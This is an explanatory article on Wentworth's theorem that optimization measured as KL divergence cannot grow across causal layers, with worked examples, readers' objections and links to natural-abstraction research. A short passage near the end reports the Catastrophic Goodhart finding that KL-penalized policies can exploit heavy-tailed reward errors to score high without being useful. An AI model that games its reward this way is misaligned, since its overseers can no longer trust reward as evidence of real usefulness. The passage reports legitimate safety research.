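# Wentworth's "Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over a Distance"

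## The claim and its proof

"Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance" is a short mathematical post by John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents. He published it on 23 May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post is about optimizers, which are things that push part of the world into a narrower range of states than it would otherwise occupy, such as a person planning a party or a trained neural network. Wentworth proves that an optimizer's effect, measured in bits, cannot be larger far away than in the optimizer's own outputs. The inequality is old and holds under the right conditions. Readers have mostly argued about those conditions and about how the bits relate to agents and power.

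The post is the fifth in Wentworth's sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models* and follows directly on *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), which Wentworth posted a week earlier. On the same day as the proof, the AI safety research podcast AXRP released episode 15 (2022), an interview about Wentworth's plan to understand agency through "natural abstractions", which are summaries of a system that keep the information relevant far away. Wentworth is interested in distance because of that plan, but the proof does not depend on it.

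### Bits of optimization

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. Wentworth introduces his measure of optimization with a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, after which the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the downward side. Going from 16 possibilities to 4 takes two halvings, and each halving counts as one bit, so the shaking did two bits of optimization.

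Counting halvings only works when the slots are equally likely. The general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which textbooks also call relative entropy. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes x, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

To compute it, we divide each outcome's probability under p by its probability under q, take the base-two logarithm, and average the results using p's probabilities as weights. For the marble, p gives 1/4 to each of the four lower slots and q gives 1/16 to every slot. The ratio is 4 for each of those four slots, log₂ 4 is 2, and the average is 2 bits, as before.

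The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The information theorist Thomas Cover proves this in a few lines in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* and lists several practical meanings of the number. One concerns an observer who sees n independent results and has to decide whether they came from p or from q. The chance that q produces results that look as if they came from p shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −nD, so a large divergence means that the two are easy to tell apart. The order of p and q matters. Swapping the marble's two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the marble could then turn up in twelve slots that the other distribution rules out.

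LessWrong's topic page *Optimization* describes an older measure, the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a result at least this good would have occurred without an optimizer. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. The marble gets the same score under both measures, since the four lower slots had a 4 in 16 chance to begin with. Unlike KL divergence, the older measure requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. KL divergence registers any difference between two distributions, whether or not anybody wanted it.

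In Wentworth's theorem, p is the optimized distribution, written "opt", which gives the probabilities of actions and later events when the optimizer is at work. The baseline, q, is the reference distribution, written "ref". The bits of optimization in a variable X, written D(X), are the divergence of its opt distribution from its ref distribution. The marble example is slightly misleading because it compares the box before and after the shaking, while the theorem compares the same thing at the same moment with and without the optimizer. The two comparisons agree if the marble, left alone, would have stayed equally likely to be in any slot. Wentworth does not prescribe a baseline. It could be uniform randomness, the outputs of a randomly initialized network when the optimizer is a trained one, or the first outputs that a search procedure tries. The proof covers all of these, though the number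 of bits depends heavily on the choice.

### Layers

Wentworth represents the world as a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A causal graph that also specifies the probability of each variable given its direct causes is a Bayes net. The graph includes the optimizer's actions, which are its direct outputs. A layer is a set of variables through which all influence from the optimizer must pass to reach anything further away, and the distance between the optimizer and a part of the graph is the number of layers between them.

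This kind of distance can be in time as well as space. In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth gives the example of planning today for a party next month. The layers could be snapshots of the state of the universe at each moment in between, though there are usually many other ways to draw them. An agent that looks after its own future is also optimizing at a distance, because its future self is many layers downstream of its present decision.

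Call the actions M₀ and the successive layers M₁, M₂ and so on. The theorem rests on one assumption about them: only the optimizer differs between opt and ref. Everything downstream follows the same rules in both cases, so the probability of each state of Mᵢ₊₁, given the state of Mᵢ, is the same under opt as under ref. A guest who gets a certain invitation reacts to it in the same way whether a careful host or a random text generator composed it. What differs is how probable that invitation was in the first place. Two distributions over actions therefore turn into two distributions over M₁, then over M₂, as each passes through the same machinery:

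P(Mᵢ₊₁ | opt) = Σ P(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ | opt), summing over the states of Mᵢ

and likewise for ref.

### The theorem

Wentworth's claim is that for every layer

D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ)

Applied repeatedly, this makes D(M₀), the bits in the actions themselves, an upper limit on the bits anywhere downstream.

The proof needs only the chain rule for KL divergence. For any two variables X and Y,

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y | X)

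Here D(X, Y) is the divergence for the pair, and D(Y | X) is the divergence between the two distributions of Y given X, averaged over X's distribution under opt. The rule holds because the probability of a pair is the probability of X times the probability of Y given X. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore splits into two factors, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

Now take two neighboring layers as the pair. Starting from the earlier one,

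D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

By assumption, Mᵢ₊₁ responds to Mᵢ in the same way under opt and ref, so D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) is zero and the pair has exactly as many bits as the earlier layer alone. Starting from the later layer instead,

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

Both lines describe the same quantity, so

D(Mᵢ) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

A divergence is never negative. Dropping D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁) can only make the right-hand side smaller or leave it alone, and the theorem follows.

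The dropped term, D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁), is exactly the number of bits lost in the step. It measures how much further evidence of the optimizer's work, on average, someone who has already seen the later layer would get from seeing the earlier one as well. If the later layer keeps everything that distinguished opt from ref, the earlier layer adds no evidence and the step loses no bits.

### One bit through a noisy relay

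Wentworth's post has no numerical example of the loss, so the one below is an original calculation. The action is a single bit. Under ref it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and under opt it is always 1, so the action has one bit of optimization. Each layer copies the previous layer's value but flips it with probability 0.1.

| Layer | Chance of a 1 under ref | Chance of a 1 under opt | Bits of optimization |
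|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ (the action) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| M₁ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| M₂ | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.320 |
| M₃ | 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.198 |

The dropped term accounts for the whole difference at each step. Between the action and M₁ it is 0.469 bits, which added to the 0.531 bits at M₁ gives the 1 bit at the action. When M₁ is 1, there is still a 10 percent chance under ref that the action was not 1, while under opt the action is certain to be 1. The dropped term measures this difference, which M₁ does not carry. After many layers, each step passes on about 64 percent of the bits that reached it, so the optimizer's influence approaches zero.

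That steady fading comes from the noise, though, and the theorem includes no noise level. If the flip probability is zero, every layer carries the full bit. Nothing is lost at a probability of one either, because each layer reliably reverses the one before, and a reliable reversal is as informative as a copy. At one half, the whole bit is lost in a single step. "Can only be lost" in Wentworth's title therefore means "cannot grow". How quickly the bits decay, if at all, depends on the particular world between the optimizer and its target.

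### The second law and the data processing inequality

Leon Lang, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam who had earlier worked on information theory, pointed out in a comment that the result was already in a standard textbook. It is an information-theoretic form of the second law of thermodynamics, and Cover and Joy Thomas treat it in section 4.4 of *Elements of Information Theory* (2006). Wentworth replied that someone was bound to have shown it before, but that he was surprised to find it on his own bookshelf.

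Wentworth's claim and proof closely match those in Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* Cover considers a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. When the same chain starts from two different distributions, the divergence between them never increases. Like Wentworth's proof, Cover's uses the chain rule to expand the divergence between the joint distributions of two neighboring states in two ways, then cancels one term and drops another. Cover also lists earlier versions of the theorem, going back to a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback.

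The claim is connected to thermodynamics through entropy, which here means the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find a system's state. If the reference distribution is uniform over m states at every layer, the bits of optimization equal log₂ m minus the entropy of the optimized distribution, so the bits can fall only if entropy rises. In the noisy relay, the entropy under opt rises from 0 to 0.469, 0.680 and 0.802 as the bits fall. Lang compared this to rooms not staying tidy: if an optimizer only creates order, one should expect the order to wear off.

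Cover shows that this version about entropy holds much less generally than the version about divergence. Entropy never falls, whatever the starting distribution, only in chains that leave a uniform distribution uniform. Other chains can reduce entropy without an optimizer. For example, a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the entropy of its position falls. Choosing the release point carefully can supply many bits of optimization at the rim, but those bits are lost by the time the marble settles, because it comes to rest in the same place regardless. Wentworth compares opt with ref at every layer, which avoids giving the optimizer credit for order that would have appeared anyway.

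Wentworth's theorem compares two possible histories, so it is also compatible with builders turning scattered materials into a far more orderly house. Writing in December 2025 about physical limits on optimization, Daniel C notes that such work lowers the entropy of only one part of the world. The agent has to shed heat into the surroundings, fill up its own memory, or use information it already shares with the thing it is arranging. Unlike the theorem, this accounting tracks a single history from beginning to end.

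Every step of the argument still works if the two distributions are swapped, so the divergence of ref from opt cannot grow either. Murray and Salakhutdinov (2008), in *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution*, show this for a chain approaching its long-run distribution, and they too describe it as a known result.

All of these are cases of the data processing inequality, the theorem that passing a variable through further noisy or deterministic steps cannot add information or make two distributions easier to tell apart. Students usually learn it in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits of information one variable gives about another. Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course, list it among the basic results of the subject. In that form, if X influences Y and only Y influences Z, then Z cannot contain more information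 about X than Y does. This follows from the divergence version because the mutual information between X and Y is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. Processing Y into Z acts on both distributions in the same way, so the divergence cannot rise.

### Must the layers come in causal order?

Lang also doubted that the textbook theorem applies to the picture in Wentworth's post. The theorem is about a chain in which each state produces the next, but some arrows in the picture run backward, from later layers to earlier ones. Lang gave the extreme case in which the action causes M₂ and M₂ then causes M₁, so that M₀ → M₂ → M₁. Wentworth's proof needs the probabilities of M₂ given M₁ to be the same under opt and ref. By Bayes' rule, those probabilities depend here on the prior probabilities of M₂, which the optimizer changes. Lang suggested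 requiring every variable in a layer to come causally after every variable in the layer before, and thought a weaker condition might be enough.

Wentworth answered that the direction of the arrows should not matter. A chain with all its arrows reversed describes the same joint distribution. More generally, the layers are nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it irrelevant to predicting those on the other. A series of nested blankets should behave like a chain regardless of the direction of the arrows inside it. Wentworth sketched this argument but did not give a full proof.

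Lang left the numbers for the counterexample to the reader, and the noisy relay example provides them. With a flip probability of 0.1 along M₀ → M₂ → M₁, the action has 1 bit, M₂ has 0.531 and M₁, now the last to receive the signal, has 0.320. In numbered order, the bits are 1, 0.320 and 0.531, so they rise from M₁ to M₂. The proof fails at the step Lang identified, because the probability of a 1 at M₂ given a 1 at M₁ is 0.9 under ref and about 0.988 under opt. Reversing the arrows of a chain does preserve each joint distribution, as Wentworth wrote, but opt and ref have different conditional probabilities after the reversal. Cover makes the same observation about running a Markov chain backward in time. The reversed process is still a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities are no longer the ones the proof relies on.

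Still, this case does not refute Wentworth's appeal to blankets, because M₁ is not a blanket here. The signal reaches M₂ without going through M₁, so even someone who knows M₁ can predict M₂ better by learning the action. When the layers are blankets, the theorem can hold despite a backward arrow. Let the action cause a variable a, let a cause M₂, let M₂ cause a variable b, and let M₁ consist of a and b. An arrow now runs from M₂ back into M₁, but the action affects M₂ only through a. With the same noise as before, the bits go 1, 0.531, 0.320, and the theorem holds. Lang's suggested condition would exclude this case, so it is stricter than necessary.

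Wentworth's sketch can become a proof if, in addition to the blankets, we require everything after the action to respond to it in the same way under opt and ref. The probabilities of Mᵢ₊₁ given both Mᵢ and the action are then the same in the two cases. If Mᵢ also screens off the action, meaning that the action adds nothing to the prediction of Mᵢ₊₁ once Mᵢ is known, then the probabilities of Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ alone are the same too, which is all the proof needs.

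Screening off requires more than all causal paths running through the layer. Suppose a sender scrambles a one-bit action with a random key, so that the message is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and a receiver with the same key unscrambles it. The action influences the receiver only through the message. Yet the message on its own is a coin flip under both opt and ref, so the action, message and receiver's copy contain 1, 0 and 1 bits of optimization. If the layer includes both the key and the message, the counts are 1, 1 and 1. Another reader in the thread had warned about the structure responsible, in which two arrows meet at a common effect, because knowing the effect links causes that were otherwise unrelated.

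A complete snapshot of the world at one moment would always include the key, but a layer made of a few summary variables might not. Cover cautions that lumping states together can destroy the Markov property, which the theorem needs. So the inequality holds when everything after the action responds to it in the same way under opt and ref, and when each layer screens off the earlier ones from the next. An optimizer that looks at the world before it acts can break the first condition, because its action then carries information about the state of the world that a blind baseline's action does not.

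## Why Wentworth studies optimization at a distance

The proof starts from a list of the optimizer's actions and works for any list. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder, and Wentworth addresses that problem in *Optimization at a Distance*. In the usual model of an agent, a line through the causal graph, called the Cartesian boundary, separates the agent from its environment. Arrows that cross it from the agent to the environment are actions, and arrows that cross it the other way are observations. Wentworth told AXRP that no physical barrier marks this boundary, so it has to come from the way we summarize the world.

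Too much crosses a boundary drawn around a human body. Molecules in a person's hair constantly bump into air molecules, and each collision is an arrow across the boundary, though nobody would call it an action. People also redraw the boundary. A driver may identify with the car more than with their own body, and someone who loses a limb stops identifying with it. We can even draw a boundary around a rock, call its effects on its surroundings "actions" and say that it optimizes them. The rock then succeeds perfectly, because anything it does counts as success.

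### Steering things far away

Wentworth deals with the rock by considering only agents that optimize something many layers away from themselves, such as the host planning next month's party. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, is similar because its actions affect later rewards only through a long chain of causes. A rock has no comparable effect. One reader pointed out that a messy room is sometimes cleaner after a person has been in it, while a rock in the corner makes almost no difference. Wentworth agreed that this was the right intuition.

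The idea that distant optimization might matter came to Wentworth from Adam Shimi, a couple of years before the post. Wentworth's first response was an objection from dynamic programming, a method that works backward from a goal to score the steps leading to it. Suppose an agent wants a high value of u(X), where X is far away. We can give each action A the score

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the average value of u(X) if the agent does A. Maximizing u′ leads to the same choices as maximizing u, so every distant goal is equivalent to some nearby one. Wentworth later decided that this was harmless, because the reverse need not hold. Scores that come from a distant goal must be equal for any two actions with the same distant effects. Scores that we assign directly to actions can be anything, including the ones that make a rock a perfect optimizer.

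That reply is incomplete, because if an agent is indifferent to everything far away, all its actions get the same score and any behavior is optimal, including a rock's. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. Bits of optimization help because they measure how far a distant layer departs from its baseline, which does not require finding a goal that fits the behavior.

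Another reader doubted that agents always aim at distant things, because bacteria follow gradients of chemicals that are right next to them. *E. coli*, for example, keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. Wentworth replied that such a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which counts as distant. But a rock also has a future state, and a third reader suggested that it might be optimizing for remaining a rock. Wentworth answers cases like this with a further condition, which the post does not develop, that real optimization should keep working when the environment changes.

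Wentworth wrote that an agent that cares only about its immediate surroundings would "mostly not be relevant to me." Shimi thought telling a rock from a human was the easy part. An incompetent agent can have goals but achieve little, so its effects alone may not show that it is an agent.

### The Telephone Theorem

If agents act on distant things, we need to know what gets through the layers in between. Wentworth had already studied this in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the layer n steps away. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ cannot rise as n grows. Since it cannot fall below zero either, it must approach a limit, so far enough down the line each step loses almost nothing. Any information that remains must therefore pass from layer to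 layer almost perfectly. The limit can be zero, as in the noisy relay.

If two neighboring layers hold exactly the same information about the message, someone who sees either layer will assign the same probabilities to the possible messages. These probabilities carry the surviving information. We can compute them from either layer and get the same result, an equality that Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the length of the message would survive if every player kept it exactly the same, even if the words changed.

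His main physical example is a box of gas, where the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so detailed knowledge of the starting state soon becomes useless. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and physicists already use these quantities to describe a gas, in the equivalent form of temperature, density and pressure. In a later account of this example, Wentworth stresses that a superintelligence could do no better, because it too would start with some uncertainty.

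Information can also persist without exact conservation. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throwing the first away, and then repeating this with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent random error, but the number of strings doubles each round, so the new errors increasingly cancel in the average length. If each cut has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 millimeter, a single string after ten rounds is typically off by about 3.2 millimeters, while the average of all 1,024 strings is off by just under 1. Further rounds hardly change the average, so it preserves information about the original length indefinitely.

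Lang found the theorem close to a tautology. Part of it is that the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ contain all the information Mₙ has about M₀. The rest is that these probabilities converge as n grows. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace them with a more useful quantity, such as a temperature or an average, but saw no general method for finding one.

Leon Lang later wrote a longer critique with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), which formally proves the theorem and questions how much it supports. Its appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), quotes Wentworth deriving a "relatively low-dimensional summary" (one with few numbers) from the theorem. The theorem does not imply this, because it also covers chains in which no detail is ever lost. Wentworth conceded that he had relied on intuitions from physics and that the claim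 was arguably false in general.

They also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while useful summaries apply at ordinary distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before it could matter in another galaxy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a similar complaint in a March 2023 review. Soares shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, but thought the mathematics was oversold. A related theorem of Wentworth's needed infinitely many variables, and Soares asked how it could explain the concept of a window when there are only finitely many windows. Soares also thought that Wentworth had assumed compact summaries exist without explaining why they do, which Soares considered the hardest part.

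It is easy to derive a finite version of the Telephone Theorem, in which the total loss across all steps cannot exceed the information at the start. If a message begins with 10 bits, at most 1,000 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, however long the line is. This limits how often large losses can happen, but it doesn't show where they happen or what the surviving information is about, so it answers only a small part of the criticism.

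### Actions as what survives

Wentworth uses the theorem to redefine actions as the summary that survives far away, rather than everything that crosses the Cartesian boundary. Observations are the corresponding summary coming in. Most collisions between hair and air then no longer count as actions, because they affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Since the summary is nearly the same from one layer to the next, we can also move the boundary outward from the driver's body to the car and still describe the same agent.

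Lang also objected that the Telephone Theorem does not show which details of a nearby object we could ignore when making predictions about many different distant ones. The theorem describes how well more and more distant layers predict a fixed M₀, and does not vary the thing to be predicted. The problem is manageable along a single series of layers, because we can group actions that lead to the same probabilities at Mₙ. Actions in the same group also lead to the same probabilities at every later layer, so the groups can merge with distance but never split. Different directions may still need different groupings. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another broadcasting the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions would yield different summaries.

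Wentworth pictures an agent as a phased array, a set of small antennas timed so that their separate waves add up to one strong beam. An agent similarly coordinates many small actions across space and time so that together they have an effect far away.

In a variation on the noisy relay, nine senders each transmit one bit, which is random under ref and always 1 under opt. Each signal flips with probability 0.1, and a receiver takes the majority. The actions have 9 bits of optimization, the nine received signals have about 4.8, and the majority result has 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a single sender. By coordinating, the senders can reliably deliver almost one full bit without violating the bound, because they use many more bits nearby.

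However, a phased array only transmits. One reader objected that the picture has no long loops in which the agent and the environment repeatedly affect each other. Wentworth agreed and said that a model of agency should combine a transmitter with a receiver. Shimi asked whether defining observations by the surviving summary assumes that the agent already has the right concepts to understand it, and suggested that an agent might observe only part of the summary.

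### How the two theorems fit together

The Telephone Theorem and the bound on bits of optimization both apply the data processing inequality, but to different pairs of distributions. The bound compares opt with ref and limits how much steering survives. The Telephone Theorem compares the joint distribution of M₀ and Mₙ with the distribution they would have if they were independent, and describes the information that survives.

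Bits of optimization and mutual information are also connected more directly. Suppose an optimizer always takes one particular action, and we count its bits of optimization at Mₙ. The average of this count over actions drawn from ref is exactly the mutual information between the action and Mₙ under ref. In the noisy relay, both possible actions give the same number of bits, so the bits of optimization at each layer equal the mutual information between the action and that layer.

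For other optimizers, if no action is more than K times as likely under opt as under ref, the bits of optimization at Mₙ are at most K times the mutual information between the action and Mₙ under ref. So if Mₙ carries no information about the action, the optimizer can't steer it. This supports what Wentworth said on AXRP, that an agent can affect distant things only through the information that reaches them.

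Optimization at a distance requires both that information survive and that the optimizer use it. The term that the proof drops makes this precise. A state's likelihood ratio is its probability under opt divided by its probability under ref. A step from one layer to the next preserves every bit of optimization exactly when each state has the same ratio as any state it can lead to. The next layer can lose every detail except this ratio without losing any bits.

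A toy gas has two possible energies, with eight arrangements of its molecules at each. Under ref, all 16 states are equally likely. Collisions then scramble the arrangement completely but don't change the energy.

| What the optimizer sets | Bits at first | Bits after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and arrangement | 4 | 1 |
| Energy only | 1 | 1 |
| Arrangement only | 3 | 0 |

In each case, the energy is the information that survives, but an optimizer has a lasting effect only if it controls the energy. The bound also avoids the complaint about infinite limits because it holds at every step. However, it is only an upper bound and does not identify the quantities an agent could use to steer.

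### Natural abstraction since 2022

Wentworth hopes that the quantities that survive over a distance are natural abstractions, concepts that many kinds of mind would arrive at independently. His longer-term aim is to find such concepts inside an AI system, pick out a good goal among them and direct the system toward it. In 2023 and 2024 he pursued this mainly through natural latents, with David Lorell. A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but include in a model to explain what we do observe. It is natural if the parts of the system being modeled are independent of one another once we know the latent (mediation), and if we can work out the latent from any one part (redundancy).

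*Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies this to the gas, using its states at two well-separated times as the parts. Chaos removes every connection between them except the energy, and either state is enough to calculate it. Everyday concepts are harder because, for example, we cannot reliably work out the general properties of dogs from a single dog, which may have three legs.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latents. They give conditions under which one agent's latents must be a function of the other's, and show that no more general conditions guarantee this without further assumptions. When the conditions hold exactly, the first agent can work out its latent from either of two parts, and the second agent's latent makes those parts independent. Given the second latent, the two calculations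 of the first are therefore independent, but they always agree. This is possible only if the second latent already fixes their result, so the first latent is a function of the second.

The guarantee also allows for approximation, which addresses one of the main complaints from 2023, but it doesn't determine which variables to treat as the parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner had given the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each position carries information about the other, but this redundancy disappears if we describe the same system by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth expects the local structure of physics to favor some descriptions strongly enough for concepts to converge.

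In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (31 December 2025), Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. Some work on them continued in 2025, but he mainly looked for the next foothold, a search he described as "wide open." The theory describes what information a summary should contain, but not how a mind would represent it or how to derive laws that relate summaries to one another. Even less is known about how trained networks come to represent the structure of their environment. Some readers thought even this was too optimistic, and one compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy. *Natural abstractions*, an undated entry in an online survey of AI safety research, puts the number of people working on the approach at one to ten full-time equivalents.

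The Telephone Theorem is still part of the program, and the year-end update lists it among the pieces that Wentworth considers established "to varying extents." In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (November 2025), he presents it as an attempt to explain shared concepts by the structure of the environment. He writes that a fuller explanation might show that information which travels far must have a certain form, and that this form splits into terms involving only a few variables each. He doesn't mention the 2022 bound in either text, probably because the bound concerns agents and their effects, while his current work is mostly about abstraction, which he thinks has to come first.

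## What the bound says about influence and power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, checked his understanding of the theorem with a video game. The game accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, and a player has an hour to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once. Kokotajlo concluded that anything the player can bring about must already have had a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. Wentworth replied that this was the correct intuition.

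Someone pressing keys at random for an hour has a 1 in 2^36,000,000 chance of entering any particular sequence, where the exponent is the number of inputs in an hour. If one sequence is certain to kill everybody, random pressing will kill everybody with at least that probability. The number 2^36,000,000 has nearly 11 million digits, so the limit rules out very little that a player might want to do.

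### Random keys or an idle player

The commenter tgbrooks objected that Kokotajlo had assumed a baseline of random key presses, although no game receives random key presses when the player walks away. A more natural baseline is an idle player, whose inputs are all zeros. Every other input sequence then has a reference probability of zero, so a player with any chance of touching a key has infinitely many bits of optimization, and the bound rules nothing out. tgbrooks was also dissatisfied with the random baseline because it makes the conclusion obvious without a theorem.

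Besides the baselines listed earlier, Wentworth's post mentions one in which the outputs are independent of one another. If this baseline keeps each output's usual frequency and removes only the dependence between outputs, the bits measure coordination, and a player who always enters the same sequence scores zero. Another reader, kave, took the reference distribution to be whatever would happen without the optimizer. In kave's view, the question of where those probabilities come from was outside the scope of Wentworth's work and resembled the same question in statistical mechanics. Wentworth agreed.

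kave also suggested a compromise, an "instinctual" player whose next key we could predict from the last few. Nobody in the thread calculated such a case, but a simpler one shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the baseline is a fidgety player who sends a 1 at each opportunity with probability 1 in 1,000. A 1 then adds about 10 bits to a player's score and a 0 adds about 0.0014.

| Baseline | Bits for sending only 0s for an hour | Bits for sending only 1s for an hour |
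|---|---|---|
| Random keys | 36 million | 36 million |
| Fidgety player | 52,000 | 359 million |
| Idle player | 0 | Infinite |

Doing nothing for an hour earns 52,000 bits against the fidgety player, who would almost never manage to stay still for that long.

In some applications, convention determines which distributions serve as opt and ref. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, and developers often penalize the model for diverging from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines this penalty with the new model as opt and the reference model as ref. Since both models assign explicit probabilities to text, developers can estimate the divergence by sampling.

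### What an average allows

Even with a fixed baseline, an optimizer with D bits can make an event more than 2^D times likelier, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose an event has a reference probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. Multiplying that by 2^10 would give about one in a thousand, but an optimizer with 10 bits can raise it to about 55 percent, some 576,000 times the original probability.

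It does this by producing the event with a probability of 55 percent and otherwise behaving as the baseline does when the event doesn't occur. The event contributes 0.55 × 19.1, or about 10.5 bits, to the average. Every other outcome is less likely than under ref, and together they contribute about −0.5 bits, so the average is 10 bits.

There is a simple general limit. Let the event have reference probability 2^−k and let the optimizer give it probability p. If we record only whether the event happened, the data processing inequality says that the divergence cannot rise, so

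D ≥ p·k − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is never more than one bit. Therefore

p ≤ (D + 1)/k

With 10 bits, an optimizer can give an event of reference probability 2^−1000 at most a 1.1 percent chance. If the optimizer makes the event certain, p is 1 and H(p) is 0, so k can be at most D. Kokotajlo's reading is therefore exact for results an optimizer can guarantee. For a result it achieves half the time, the reference probability may be as low as 2^−(2D+2).

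The stricter rule about multiplying probabilities needs a cap, K, on how many times as likely any action can be under opt as under ref. No later event can then exceed that ratio, because its probability is a weighted sum of the action probabilities. With random key presses as the baseline, every sequence starts at 2^−36,000,000 and no probability can exceed 1, so K is at most 2^36,000,000. Kokotajlo's figure therefore holds under the stricter rule too, but this relies on the uniform baseline that tgbrooks disputed.

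KL divergence is an average, so it can be a weak safeguard against rare, extreme outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied models trained on a reward that contains errors, with a penalty for diverging from a base model. When the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. This is possible because moving a little probability onto outputs with enormous errors hardly changes the average divergence. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors.

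### Divergence without narrowing

Wentworth introduces optimization as compression into fewer states, and Leon Lang doubted that KL divergence measures this. An optimizer that shifts a bell curve by 10 standard deviations scores about 72 bits, even though the curve stays just as wide. Halving the curve's width around the same center scores only 0.46 bits, while doubling it scores 1.16. An optimizer that makes outcomes less predictable can therefore score higher than one that makes them more predictable.

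Lang was also unsure how to interpret the asymmetry between opt and ref. The same two curves, one twice as wide as the other, give 0.46 bits or 1.16 bits depending on which is opt. With opt first, as in Wentworth's definition, the score is high when the optimizer often produces things that would otherwise be improbable, while with ref first it is high when the optimizer avoids things that would otherwise be common. Wentworth's order is the natural one for measuring how surprising an optimizer's results would be without the optimizer.

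Lang suggested that both problems would go away if the reference distribution were always uniform, since the bits would then measure only the loss of entropy. But uniformly random actions usually don't lead to uniformly random results further away. Which distribution counts as uniform also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, a room has an even chance of being tidy if the only states we list are "tidy" and "untidy", but is extremely unlikely to be tidy if we list every arrangement of the objects in it.

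Narrowing also doesn't guarantee that there is an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research wiki on agent foundations, gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a small space when the water could otherwise end up almost anywhere, but we wouldn't normally call the cap an optimizer. According to the page, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

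### Measures that include a goal

Wentworth's count also doesn't depend on whether a change is good for anyone, unlike the older measure in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which is based on the chance of doing at least as well without an optimizer. The two measures give different results even in a small example with eight outcomes that are equally likely under ref.

| Behavior | Yudkowsky's measure, in bits | KL divergence, in bits |
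|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the best outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Always reaches the second best | 2 | 3 |
| Always reaches the worst | 0 | 3 |
| Picks at random | 1.09 on average | 0 |

Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes success from failure, but luck can also raise the score. The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so a second-best outcome scores the same whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

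Wentworth had tried to include the strength of preferences a year before the theorem, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). The idea is to turn a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, into a goal distribution that makes better outcomes more probable. Giving each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x) is one way to do it. An efficient code for that distribution uses short descriptions for good outcomes. If someone wants a house, for instance, the code describes a world with a finished house in fewer bits than a world with a pile of lumber. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of the description, which splits into two parts:

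average length = H(X) + D(actual ‖ goal)

The first term is the entropy of the outcome and the second is its divergence from the goal distribution, so an agent does well by making the world predictable and similar to the goal. In 2021, divergence measured how far the world still was from a goal. It has the opposite role in the 2022 theorem, where it measures how far an optimizer has moved the world from a baseline.

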